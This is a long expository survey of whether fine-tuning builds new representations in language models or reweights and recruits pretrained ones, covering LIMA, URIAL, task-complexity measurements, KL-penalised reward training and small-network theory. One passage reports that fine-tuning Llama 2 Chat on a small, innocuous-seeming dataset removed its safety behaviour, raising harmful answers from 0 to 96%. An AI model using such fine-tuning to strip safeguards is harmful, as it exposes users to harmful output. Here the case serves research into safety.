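# Fine-tuning as recruitment or reweighting of pretrained representations

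## What fine-tuning could change inside a model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests or works through mathematical problems. It takes far less data and computing time than the earlier training, yet it changes behaviour a great deal. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning builds new representations, which are internal states that carry information about something and that later processing uses for that information. Another is that it mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing representations and what it uses them for.

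The best-known version of the latter view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly selects how the model expresses them. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) notes some findings that fit this hypothesis. For example, a suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples can draw much of an assistant's behaviour out of a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. If the hypothesis is right, a model that declines to insult people may still have all the knowledge and abilities needed to insult them. Whether it is right also bears on whether trained models want anything.

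### From predicting text to answering questions

A base model is a neural network trained only to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During this first phase of training, called pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (billions of numbers, in current models) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model has no fixed role, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet, because its training text contained both.

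The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI make the training stages easy to follow because the developers released the data and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen areas such as mathematics and code, then a stage on long documents. The developers deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data. The base model had therefore processed assistant-like text before fine-tuning, which matters when interpreting a finding that some ability "was already there" in a modern base model.

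Fine-tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on example conversations, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, until it reproduces the assistant's side. Preference optimisation comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used in Olmo 3, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer receives a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, for example of a mathematical result. Ettinger and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the other two stages, which lets researchers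 study its effect alone.

Fine-tuning is much smaller in scale than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150 thousand preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days, with roughly 47 spent on the base model and 9 on everything after it, including repeated runs to find good settings.

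### Activations, features and ways of testing them

As a model processes a prompt, each of its several dozen layers computes a vector of numbers, h, at every token position. These vectors are the model's activations, and they vary with the prompt while the weights stay fixed. The model generates its answer from the activations at the last position, so the layers have to carry information about a text earlier in the prompt to that position.

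A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to one recognisable property, such as hostile language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the usual way to measure a feature's strength, which is to multiply each number in h by the matching number in the direction and add up the products. The survey also sets a causal condition that raising or suppressing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the property. Some properties do not fit a single direction, and the survey treats the linear picture as a useful approximation.

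Researchers test whether activations carry a property by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it or that the model's own processing had much to do with it. In Laubrock's study, probes on the activations of several models could tell human-written German chat messages from AI-written ones with a median sensitivity (d′, which is 0 at chance) of 1.35. But a probe on the average of the raw input vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached 1.48, and a classifier that only counted words reached 1.73. Most of what the probes picked up was ordinary vocabulary and style. Failure is ambiguous too, as Barez and colleagues warn, because the probe may be too weak to extract what the activations contain.

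Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its output. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes. They often compute the direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without a property, such as hostility, from the average on texts with it. If adding the "hostile" direction makes the output more hostile, the direction causally influences the output. However, according to the survey, the added vector may work through pathways the model does not normally use, and a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another.

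A layer multiplies an incoming vector z by a weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W and trains only an addition, ΔW = BA, where A and B are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million for full fine-tuning. A rank-1 update is about as close as a neural network comes to a literal connection between two features, because it adds one direction to the output in proportion to how far z points along another.

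*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) splits what a trained low-rank update adds into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the constant part alone kept 85% of the gain from adaptation. A constant vector cannot itself distinguish one input from another, so when it is enough, the frozen model must be computing what distinguishes one answer from another. However, the varying part still kept 61% of the gain with the constant part removed, so the split is less clean than the 85% figure suggests.

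### Reweighting, recruitment and creation

Suppose a direction d in a base model signals hostile text, with strength a = d·h, where h is the model's activation vector. On friendly prompts a is 0, and on hostile ones it is 4. The feature has a weight of 2 on each hostile word, so it adds 2a to that word's score. The network exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, so the 8 extra points on a hostile prompt multiply the odds of a hostile word by almost 3,000. Developers then fine-tune the model until it stops exchanging insults.

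In the simplest case, fine-tuning lowers the weight connecting a to hostile words from 2 to 0.2. A hostile prompt now adds 0.8 points instead of 8, and the odds of a hostile word drop by a factor of about 1,300. This is reweighting, in which an existing representation counts for more or less in a role it already had. The base model's probe for hostility works as well as before, because a is still 4. Steering along d still pushes towards hostile words, but a tenth as strongly, and restoring the single weight restores the old behaviour. Reweighting can also happen upstream. If fine-tuning left the weight at 2 but reduced a to 0.4, the output would be identical, but the feature would measure as weaker and steering along d would have its full original effect.

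In recruitment, by contrast, fine-tuning gives an existing representation a new use. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers insults politely because training added a connection, of weight 1, from a to the polite reply. Steering along d would make that reply more likely in the fine-tuned model but have no effect on it in the base model. Deleting d from the fine-tuned model's activations on a hostile prompt would remove the likelihood added by the new connection. The most informative test is to copy the base model's value of a into the fine-tuned model. If the polite reply follows, the original signal was sufficient and fine-tuning changed only how the model uses it.

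Fine-tuning could create a new representation. Suppose developers invent a code and train a model to reply politely to insults written in it and normally to friendly messages written in it. Before training, no probe could use the model's activations to separate the coded insults from the coded friendly messages in a way that generalises to new messages. After training, a direction separates them, and the new behaviour depends on it. Copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model fails to produce this behaviour because those activations lack the signal.

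In real cases, it is harder to tell whether fine-tuning has created a new representation or reused an old one. A feature for "hostile towards the assistant, as opposed to hostile towards someone in a quoted story" might combine directions that the base model already had, and whether to call the combination new is partly a matter of definition. The working test here is whether the base model had the representation in usable form. A simple probe can check this better than a powerful one, because a powerful probe may compute the property itself. Fine-tuning could also delete an existing ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) consider this hypothesis in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, along with the hypothesis that the model learns a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that is still in place. To tell these apart, they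 retrain the model briefly on the old task. If the ability returns after a few steps, it was probably never deleted.

How much fine-tuning appears to change a model also depends on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations before and after supervised fine-tuning by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity stayed above 0.96 for raw activations but fell as low as 0.557 once a sparse autoencoder had split them into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The raw figure alone would suggest that almost nothing had changed. The lower figure does not establish that fine-tuning created new features, since a different mix of old ones would also reduce the similarity. Tools that search directly for features unique to the fine-tuned model can misidentify an old feature as new when training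 has rotated its direction, as Barez and colleagues describe.

Laubrock's other test case comes close to recruitment in real models. The models had to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. In all six base models, probes could read the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly from the activations, but several of the models gave answers that did not reflect it. Fine-tuning corrected the answers. To locate the change responsible, Laubrock copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of four models. From the middle layers onward, the change was at the positions after the statement, which in the standard prompt hold only the instruction to answer with one word and the cue for the answer. This is what one would expect if training had changed how the models use a truth signal they already had. In the earlier layers, however, changes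 to the representation of the statement itself contributed, strongly in one of the four models. The evidence therefore favours a new readout over a new representation, but does not rule out some change to the representation.

### What reward training does to the probabilities of answers

Reward training has a mathematical description that seems, at first, to settle the matter in favour of reweighting. Developers rarely maximise reward alone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best solution would then put all probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. The standard remedy is a penalty for leaving the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the old probability of an answer y to some prompt, π(y) for the new one and r(y) for the reward. Training then seeks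 the π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old, and β sets its price. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. Require the probabilities to sum to one, set the derivative for each answer to zero, and log π(y) comes out as log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Hence

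π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the total equal 1. The form is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers on fine-tuning largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with old probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards 0 and 1, and let β be 0.25. The factor for the rewarded answer is exp(4), about 54.6, and the factor for the other is 1. Multiplying the old probabilities by these factors gives 5.46 for the rewarded answer and 0.9 for the other, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14. If β were 1, the penalty for departing from the old probabilities would be much larger, and the rewarded answer would reach only 0.23.

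The formula literally reweights outputs. It multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward, so two answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities. An answer that started at zero probability stays there, whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the corresponding point about very small β, that probability concentrates on the best answers among those the starting model supports.

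This limit is weak, because language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero and the exponential factor can be enormous. With β at 0.05, an answer that starts at one in a million ends up above 0.99 at the optimum if it earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. In practice, though, training learns from answers the model generates, and it may never generate that one. The meaning of "old" is also somewhat ambiguous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the starting point is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, so an answer that is fairly likely there may have been very unlikely in the base model. Korbak and colleagues also observe that the network may be unable to express the formula's ideal distribution with any setting of its weights.

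More importantly, the formula contains no activations, so different changes inside the model can produce the same output probabilities. On the hostile prompt, where a = 4, suppose the insult has probability 0.9 and the polite reply 0.1. To reach 0.86, the polite reply must gain 4 points on the insult. Fine-tuning could achieve this by lowering the weight from a to the insult from 2 to 1, which is reweighting inside the model as well as at the output. It could also add a connection of weight 1 from a to the polite reply, which is recruitment, or form a new feature that adds 4 points to the polite reply on this prompt.

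Some rewards can require fine-tuning to create a new representation inside the model, even when the ideal outputs only reweight the old ones. Suppose a polite reply earns a reward only on prompts that carry some arbitrary mark. The ideal distribution over replies to each prompt is still an exponential tilt of the base model's probabilities. But the model can apply different tilts to marked and unmarked prompts only if something in its activations distinguishes them. If nothing in the base model does, training has to create it.

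### Describing and directing

An old example from philosophy helps explain the link to wanting. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) retells Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which a shopper can use either to decide what to buy or as an inventory of what is already in the bag. If the list and the bag don't match, the shopper should change the bag if the list is for shopping, but correct the list if it is an inventory. In Anscombe's original, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the shopper has one list and a detective who follows him writes another, recording what he takes. Millikan's version with a single list is more useful here because it separates what a representation is about from what it is used for.

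A representation is descriptive if it is supposed to match how things are, as a belief is, and directive if its function is to bring about what it represents, as with a desire. A base model plausibly has many descriptive representations, including ones of what people in a text want and whether their plans are succeeding, because these help it predict the next word. If fine-tuning gave one of these the function of guiding the model's own outputs towards the state it represents, that representation would become directive, and the trained model would have at least one ingredient of a desire.

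There is some evidence that fine-tuning may recruit representations a model already has. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained language models on a text-based maze, with a reward for one kind of tile and a penalty for another. Steering along the directions associated with the two tiles had the same effect on models that had never trained on the maze, and the experimenters inferred that training had recruited an existing axis. If so, training linked reward to a state that tracks how well things are going. It would take further evidence to show that this state also guides the model towards success.

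Recruitment alone does not make a representation directive. In the toy model, the hostility feature starts to trigger polite replies, but it does not become a desire for hostility. It still has to match the text, and polite replies do not make the text more hostile. Beliefs also guide action without being desires. A directive representation in that model would be something like "this conversation is civil", which would shape replies until the conversation became civil. Training could in principle produce it from pretrained representations or from new ones. Millikan argues that a single state can both describe and direct, so a feature that still tracks its old property after fine-tuning might also have become directive.

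## How little information it takes to adapt a pretrained model

If fine-tuning mostly puts existing representations to use, turning a base model into an assistant should take few examples, few changed weights or perhaps only a good prompt. Researchers tested this on chat assistants in 2023, and by 2026 they could measure in bits how much information the adaptation takes.

### LIMA and URIAL

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" to mean the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. They reasoned that if alignment mainly teaches a model which formats to use with people, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. They took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow,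 wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated its answer equal to or better than that of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, the figure was 65%. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a smaller model, using up to sixteen times as many examples did not improve the ratings. Zhou and colleagues credited the quality and variety of their examples, but careful selection may matter less than they thought. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) got consistently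 better results by fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from standard datasets.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, generated answers with the assistant Llama 2 Chat, without doing any fine-tuning of their own. At each token, they gave its base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant had chosen. That token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", which set the tone of an answer or introduce a refusal. These percentages understate the difference in behaviour, because the base model had the assistant's own words to continue from. An answer that opens with "Sorry" may differ throughout from one that opens with "Sure", yet this method could count only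 one changed token.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three sample exchanges in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 test prompts from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, ahead of its developers' fine-tuned version at 4.44. The smallest Llama 2 base model averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, slightly behind the fine-tuned version's 4.47. URIAL also raised that base model's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29.

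A prompt changes no weights, so a prompted base model uses only what pretraining built. URIAL is therefore good evidence that a model could behave like a 2023 chat assistant without new representations, but it does not show that fine-tuning produces the behaviour in the same way. Lin and colleagues also cautioned that mathematics, coding and agentic tasks might still need fine-tuning, and developers now devote much of their fine-tuning to such tasks.

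### Task complexity

A thousand examples, a prompt and a low-rank update are hard to compare because they come in different units. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) converts all three into the length of a computer program.

They define a task T by its possible inputs, a probability distribution p over those inputs, and a function S that scores an answer. For school mathematics, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and S would give 1 for "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. The score of a program P is its average over inputs x drawn from p:

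score(P) = E[ S(x, P(x)) ]

The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of word problems by itself would have to include a command of English, a way of planning the steps and the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them:

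C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two complexities is the amount of information the model contains about the task. Task complexity is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a particular string, but it covers a whole distribution of inputs and allows imperfect answers.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own, but with a pretrained model, a short program can reach a high score on them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length rather than setting thresholds for "short" and "high".

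No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so their figures are upper bounds. They counted the bits in a Python script and in any data or weights it loaded, but not those in standard software libraries. They did not estimate the unconditional complexity C(T_δ), so they could not calculate how much information a model contains about a task.

They look for short programs in three ways:

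- **Few data.** The program contains a compressed set of training examples. It unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model itself does the compressing, so a token to which it gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a token at 1/1,024 costs ten. Text that the model already predicts well is therefore very cheap.
- **Few parameters.** The program contains a trained low-rank update to the weights. Only the stored numbers count towards its length, even if finding them took training on several hundred thousand examples. A short program may thus be expensive to find.
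- **Control at inference.** The program contains a compressed prompt, either a few examples or a URIAL-style explanation with examples, and leaves the weights alone.

### How short the programs are

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion. In most experiments they used versions from the end of the first pretraining stage, which for Olmo 3 comes before the midtraining that deliberately adds instructions and written-out reasoning. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school word problems; translation from English to French; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules such as "use only lowercase".

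Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest Olmo model's score to 72.2%. The script takes up more than half of that length, which leaves fewer than 200 bytes for everything specific to the task. Nobody could fit the ability to solve word problems into 200 bytes, so the model must have had most of it already. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

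With about 151 kilobytes, the largest model reached 78.4% on GSM8K. For comparison, a rank-8 update to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is 131 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and the text used to pretrain Olmo 3 is roughly 24 terabytes. In general, prompts worked best at the shortest lengths, small training sets at intermediate lengths, and weight updates at the longest.

The researchers then applied the same methods to untrained, pretrained and fully fine-tuned versions of the two smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, pretraining raised the best score they could reach from 1.1% to 67.6% on GSM8K, and from 26.6% to 68.5% on IFEval. But reaching those scores took programs of about 5 million bits for GSM8K and 25 million for IFEval. Surprisingly, IFEval needed the longer program, though it largely tests control of format, which the original hypothesis treats as the easy part.

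SmolLM3 needed far more information. Its GSM8K score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of all its weights. A program that long effectively replaces the model with a fully fine-tuned copy. Pretraining had made SmolLM3's best score reachable, but not with a short program.

After post-training, which covers all the fine-tuning stages, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further gain. For the Olmo model, that is about 1/500 of the length at which gains leveled off before post-training on GSM8K, and about 1/2,500 on IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining easier to access. But the post-training data for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the effect, as they acknowledge. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best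 GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than shorten the program needed to reach a score that was already possible.

### What a new output layer can copy

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define "superficial" by where a change happens in the model. The layers of a language model produce a vector h, and a final matrix W turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues freeze the base model's layers and train only a change to W, so that the scores become (W + ΔW)h and the resulting token probabilities match those of the fine-tuned model as closely as possible. Because the layers that relate tokens to one another stay the same, Chen and colleagues count what the patched model gains as superficial knowledge and what it still lacks compared with the fine-tuned model as deeper knowledge.

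For Llama 2, this superficial part accounted for all of the improvement in toxicity and safety, 78% of that in truthfulness and 58% of that in mathematics. The table shows the shares for each model, which were calculated from the reported scores by dividing the patched model's gain by the fine-tuned model's gain.

| Model | Avoiding toxic text | Refusing harmful requests | Truthful answers | School mathematics |
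|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 93% | 74% | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 100% | 100% | 74% | 38% |

The tests of harmful requests and truthfulness had only 100 questions each, so small differences between models mean little, but the broad pattern is consistent. To produce refusals, fine-tuning needs only to change how the model maps its final activations to outputs, which would be reweighting or recruitment at the last step. It is unclear how selective the new mapping is, because a model that refused everything would also get perfect scores for toxicity and safety.

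One of the mathematics problems, which asks for the total cost of three kinds of pastry, shows what the patch cannot copy. The base model just adds the three prices per dozen. The patched model sets the problem out in the fine-tuned model's orderly style and correctly calculates the subtotals as $204, $160 and $330, but then gives their sum as $894. The fine-tuned model gets $694. Even given the fine-tuned model's working, the base model would have written 8 as the first digit of the total. More generally, the patched model matched the fine-tuned one almost exactly over the first ten or so tokens of an answer and less well after that.

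In the same experiments, the 2023 methods were limited outside conversation. Meta's fine-tuning had raised the smaller Llama 2 model's score on school mathematics from 3.7% to 23.0%. From the same starting point, the URIAL prompt raised it only to 4.9%, and the LIMA examples to 5.8%. URIAL consistently failed on Alibaba's Qwen models, often because the model ended its answer immediately.

A good part of mathematical skill is deep by Chen and colleagues' definition, although Vergara-Browne and colleagues could bring it out with a few hundred bytes. The two groups used different models, but their definitions would disagree even on the same model. A short prompt affects the activations in every layer, so it can trigger computations that a new output layer cannot. The output layer is also large, with about 131 million weights in the smaller Llama 2 model. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained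 only that layer in Olmo 3, they got long programs with low scores. They see no reason to call knowledge superficial only when a linear readout can extract it.

### The saturation objection

If fine-tuning only selects a format, its benefits should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that they do not. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require combining several facts. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

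P ∝ D^(1/b)

If 1/b were 0.1, for instance, every tenfold increase in examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. Each further gain requires more examples, but accuracy keeps rising until it nears its ceiling.

Raghavendra and colleagues also used GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as more examples were added. These results fit the original hypothesis for style but not for skill.

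They also question LIMA's evaluation method. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the LIMA paper's instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%. The LIMA paper relied mainly on human judges, but it also found that GPT-4 agreed with them almost as often as they agreed with each other. Such preferences show how an answer comes across and can be badly misleading about whether it is correct.

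Another of their experiments used questions about 100 news events from after the end of Llama 3's pretraining data, such as who the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 is. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, while a version fine-tuned to reason in steps using only older facts answered 71% correctly. Fine-tuning had evidently improved a general procedure for combining facts, since it could not have taught the answers.

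Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not supply all of a model's capabilities, because fine-tuned models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". This distinction matters when asking whether fine-tuning creates new representations, because a model that applies an existing procedure more reliably may only have reweighted or recruited what it had. Accuracy can rise in either case, so a rising accuracy curve does not show which one occurred.

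Lambert (2025) raises a related objection in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many early papers after ChatGPT suggested that a little fine-tuning on examples could approximate training on human feedback, but later work repeatedly found that strong models needed training on human feedback. In the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert grants that the hypothesis captures an important intuition but argues that it is wrong about the big picture. A few thousand examples can raise scores on chat benchmarks without improving harder capabilities. By contrast, improvements to post-training raised the average score of OLMoE, another open model, from 35 to 48, with most of pretraining left unchanged.

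Even so, Lambert's essay defends an "elicitation" view, in which post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours that the base model already has. Lambert objects to the word "superficial" and to the idea that a small dataset is enough.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the critics by including the target score in the definition. Adaptation can take little information up to one level of performance and a great deal more beyond it. Their largest model needed 545 bytes to reach 72.2% on GSM8K and about 275 times as many to reach 78.4%, and even their longest programs did not substantially improve on that. If the first gains take little information and later ones take more and more, one would expect steadily rising curves like those of Raghavendra and colleagues.

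This reply reconciles the findings but makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because with no limit on the program's length and no minimum score, almost any result fits it to some degree. The individual measurements are more informative than the verdict. They support the hypothesis strongly for the largest model, at 72%, and weakly for SmolLM3, at its best score.

### Small additions with large effects

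Even when a model can be adapted with very little information, that doesn't show what kind of change it has undergone. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to LIMA's 1,000 training examples, the model's failures in conversation fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They reasonably took this as a sign that the ability to converse came from pretraining. But a small amount of training can also reverse a model's behavior. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on a small, apparently harmless dataset that earlier researchers had designed to undermine its safety training, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 96%. Applying a linear patch extracted from the original chat model to the fine-tuned model's output scores brought the rate down to 8%.

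Adding a connection between existing representations can also take little information. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 update connecting the toy model's hostility feature to the polite reply would take two lists of 4,096 numbers, or 16 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A program that makes this update could be even shorter if it computed the hostility direction by comparing the model's activations on a few hostile and friendly sentences. Weakening an existing connection could take a program of similar length, so program length does not distinguish recruitment from reweighting.

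A short program also doesn't rule out that fine-tuning created a new representation. Suppose a model should reply politely only when the number of characters in the prompt is a multiple of seven. One line of Python can check this, so the program can be very short even if nothing in the model tracks the property. In that case, fine-tuning the model to follow the rule without outside help would require a new representation.

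The importance of a change also has little to do with the length of the program that specifies it. Once the program has specified a connection, reversing the connection's sign takes one more bit, and that bit can determine whether the model's replies tend to bring about a state or prevent it.

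## Theory and small models in which the pretrained ability is known

Researchers can determine what kind of change fine-tuning makes in some small networks. A few are simple enough that researchers can work out mathematically what training does to every weight. Others were pretrained on tasks that the researchers designed, so the researchers know which abilities these networks had before fine-tuning.

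### Lazy and rich training

Theorists distinguish two regimes of training. In the lazy regime, the features that a network computes from its input barely change, and training only finds new combinations of them. In the rich regime, the features change to suit the task.

Retraining only a network's output layer is lazy by construction, because the features cannot change. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) describes an experiment in which "Alice" trains a network on a "dog and cat" task and "Bob" reuses it for other pairs. On "camel and bed" and "cattle and bed", which correlate with Alice's task, Bob got high accuracy before any retraining. On "coffee and coin" and "coffee and bread", which do not, his accuracy started slightly below chance and improved once he retrained the output layer. The frozen features evidently carried some information about coffee and coins,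 although Alice had trained them only on dogs and cats.

When training updates every layer, the regime depends on how large the weights are at the start. Take a network with one input x, one hidden weight w and one output weight v, so that its output is βx with β = vw. Let g be the rate at which the error falls as β rises. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to that weight's own effect on the error, so v changes at rate wg and w at rate vg. It follows that β changes at the rate

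dβ/dt = (w² + v²) g

Suppose fine-tuning starts with the output weight v at 0 and has to raise β to 1. If the hidden weight w starts at 2, it ends at about 2.06, while v ends at about 0.49. This is lazy training, because nearly all the change is in v. If w instead starts at 0.01, training is rich, because both weights end close to 1 and w has grown a hundredfold.

In a network with many features, the same equation explains why rich training tends to use only a few of them. When w and v are tiny, β grows slowly at first and then faster and faster, so a feature with a small head start can fit the data before the others have grown much. When w is large, w² + v² hardly changes, so all the useful features grow steadily and contribute to the fit.

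### What decides between reuse and new learning

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to pretraining followed by fine-tuning. It studies diagonal linear networks, which amount to many copies of the small network, one for each input dimension, with their outputs added together. Each dimension has a positive and a negative pathway, so that its coefficient can start at zero and take either sign. A feature here is a single input dimension.

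In their standard case, the answer in the pretraining task depends on a random tenth of the dimensions. The fine-tuning task may depend on the same dimensions, some of them, or entirely different ones. Before fine-tuning, the researchers keep only the hidden weights and reset the output weights to a chosen value.

If there are fewer fine-tuning examples than dimensions, many different sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that training selects the set with the smallest total penalty. With the output weights reset to zero, the penalty for giving a dimension the coefficient β is

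q(β) = (s/4) · [ 1 − √(1 + u²) + u · arcsinh(u) ], where u = 2β/s

and s depends on β₀, the coefficient that the dimension had after pretraining:

s = 2c(1 + λ) · [ 1 + √(1 + (β₀/c)²) ]

The other two quantities describe the weights before pretraining. The overall scale, c, is w² + v², and the relative scale, λ, is (w² − v²)/c. λ ranges from −1, when the output weights are much larger than the hidden weights, to 1, when they are much smaller.

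When s is large, the penalty for using a dimension is small, roughly β²/2s. Suppose c is 0.001, λ is 0 and pretraining gave the active dimensions a coefficient of 3.16, as in the paper's standard case. The penalty for a coefficient of 1 is then about 0.08 on a dimension that pretraining used and about 2.95, or 38 times as much, on an unused one. The network will therefore use old features unless the new data rule that out. If c is 100 instead, both penalties are about 0.00125, and pretraining has no influence on which features the network uses.

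When the relative scale λ is close to −1, the hidden weights stay comparatively small even after pretraining, so the network carries little over into fine-tuning and uses new dimensions almost as readily as old ones. But λ does not affect the function that the network learns in pretraining, so two networks can behave identically before fine-tuning and differ in how much they reuse their features afterwards. If something similar holds for language models, tests of a base model's behaviour cannot predict whether fine-tuning will reuse its existing features.

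Anguita and colleagues also prove that stronger reuse of pretrained features limits how strongly a network can prefer to use few features. They measure reuse by how steeply the penalty on a dimension falls as its pretrained coefficient rises, on a scale from 0 to −1, where −1 means that doubling the pretrained coefficient halves the penalty. They measure the preference for few features by the power of β with which the penalty grows, which ranges from 1 (the strongest preference) to 2. The sum of these two numbers is always between 1 and 2. A network with the strongest reuse, −1, must therefore have a power of 2, so it relies on all the old features rather than singling out the few that the new task needs. The table lists the resulting regimes.

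| Regime | Weights before pretraining | What fine-tuning tends to do | Task that suits it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Small, hidden layer dominant | Recombine the old features | Uses all the old features |
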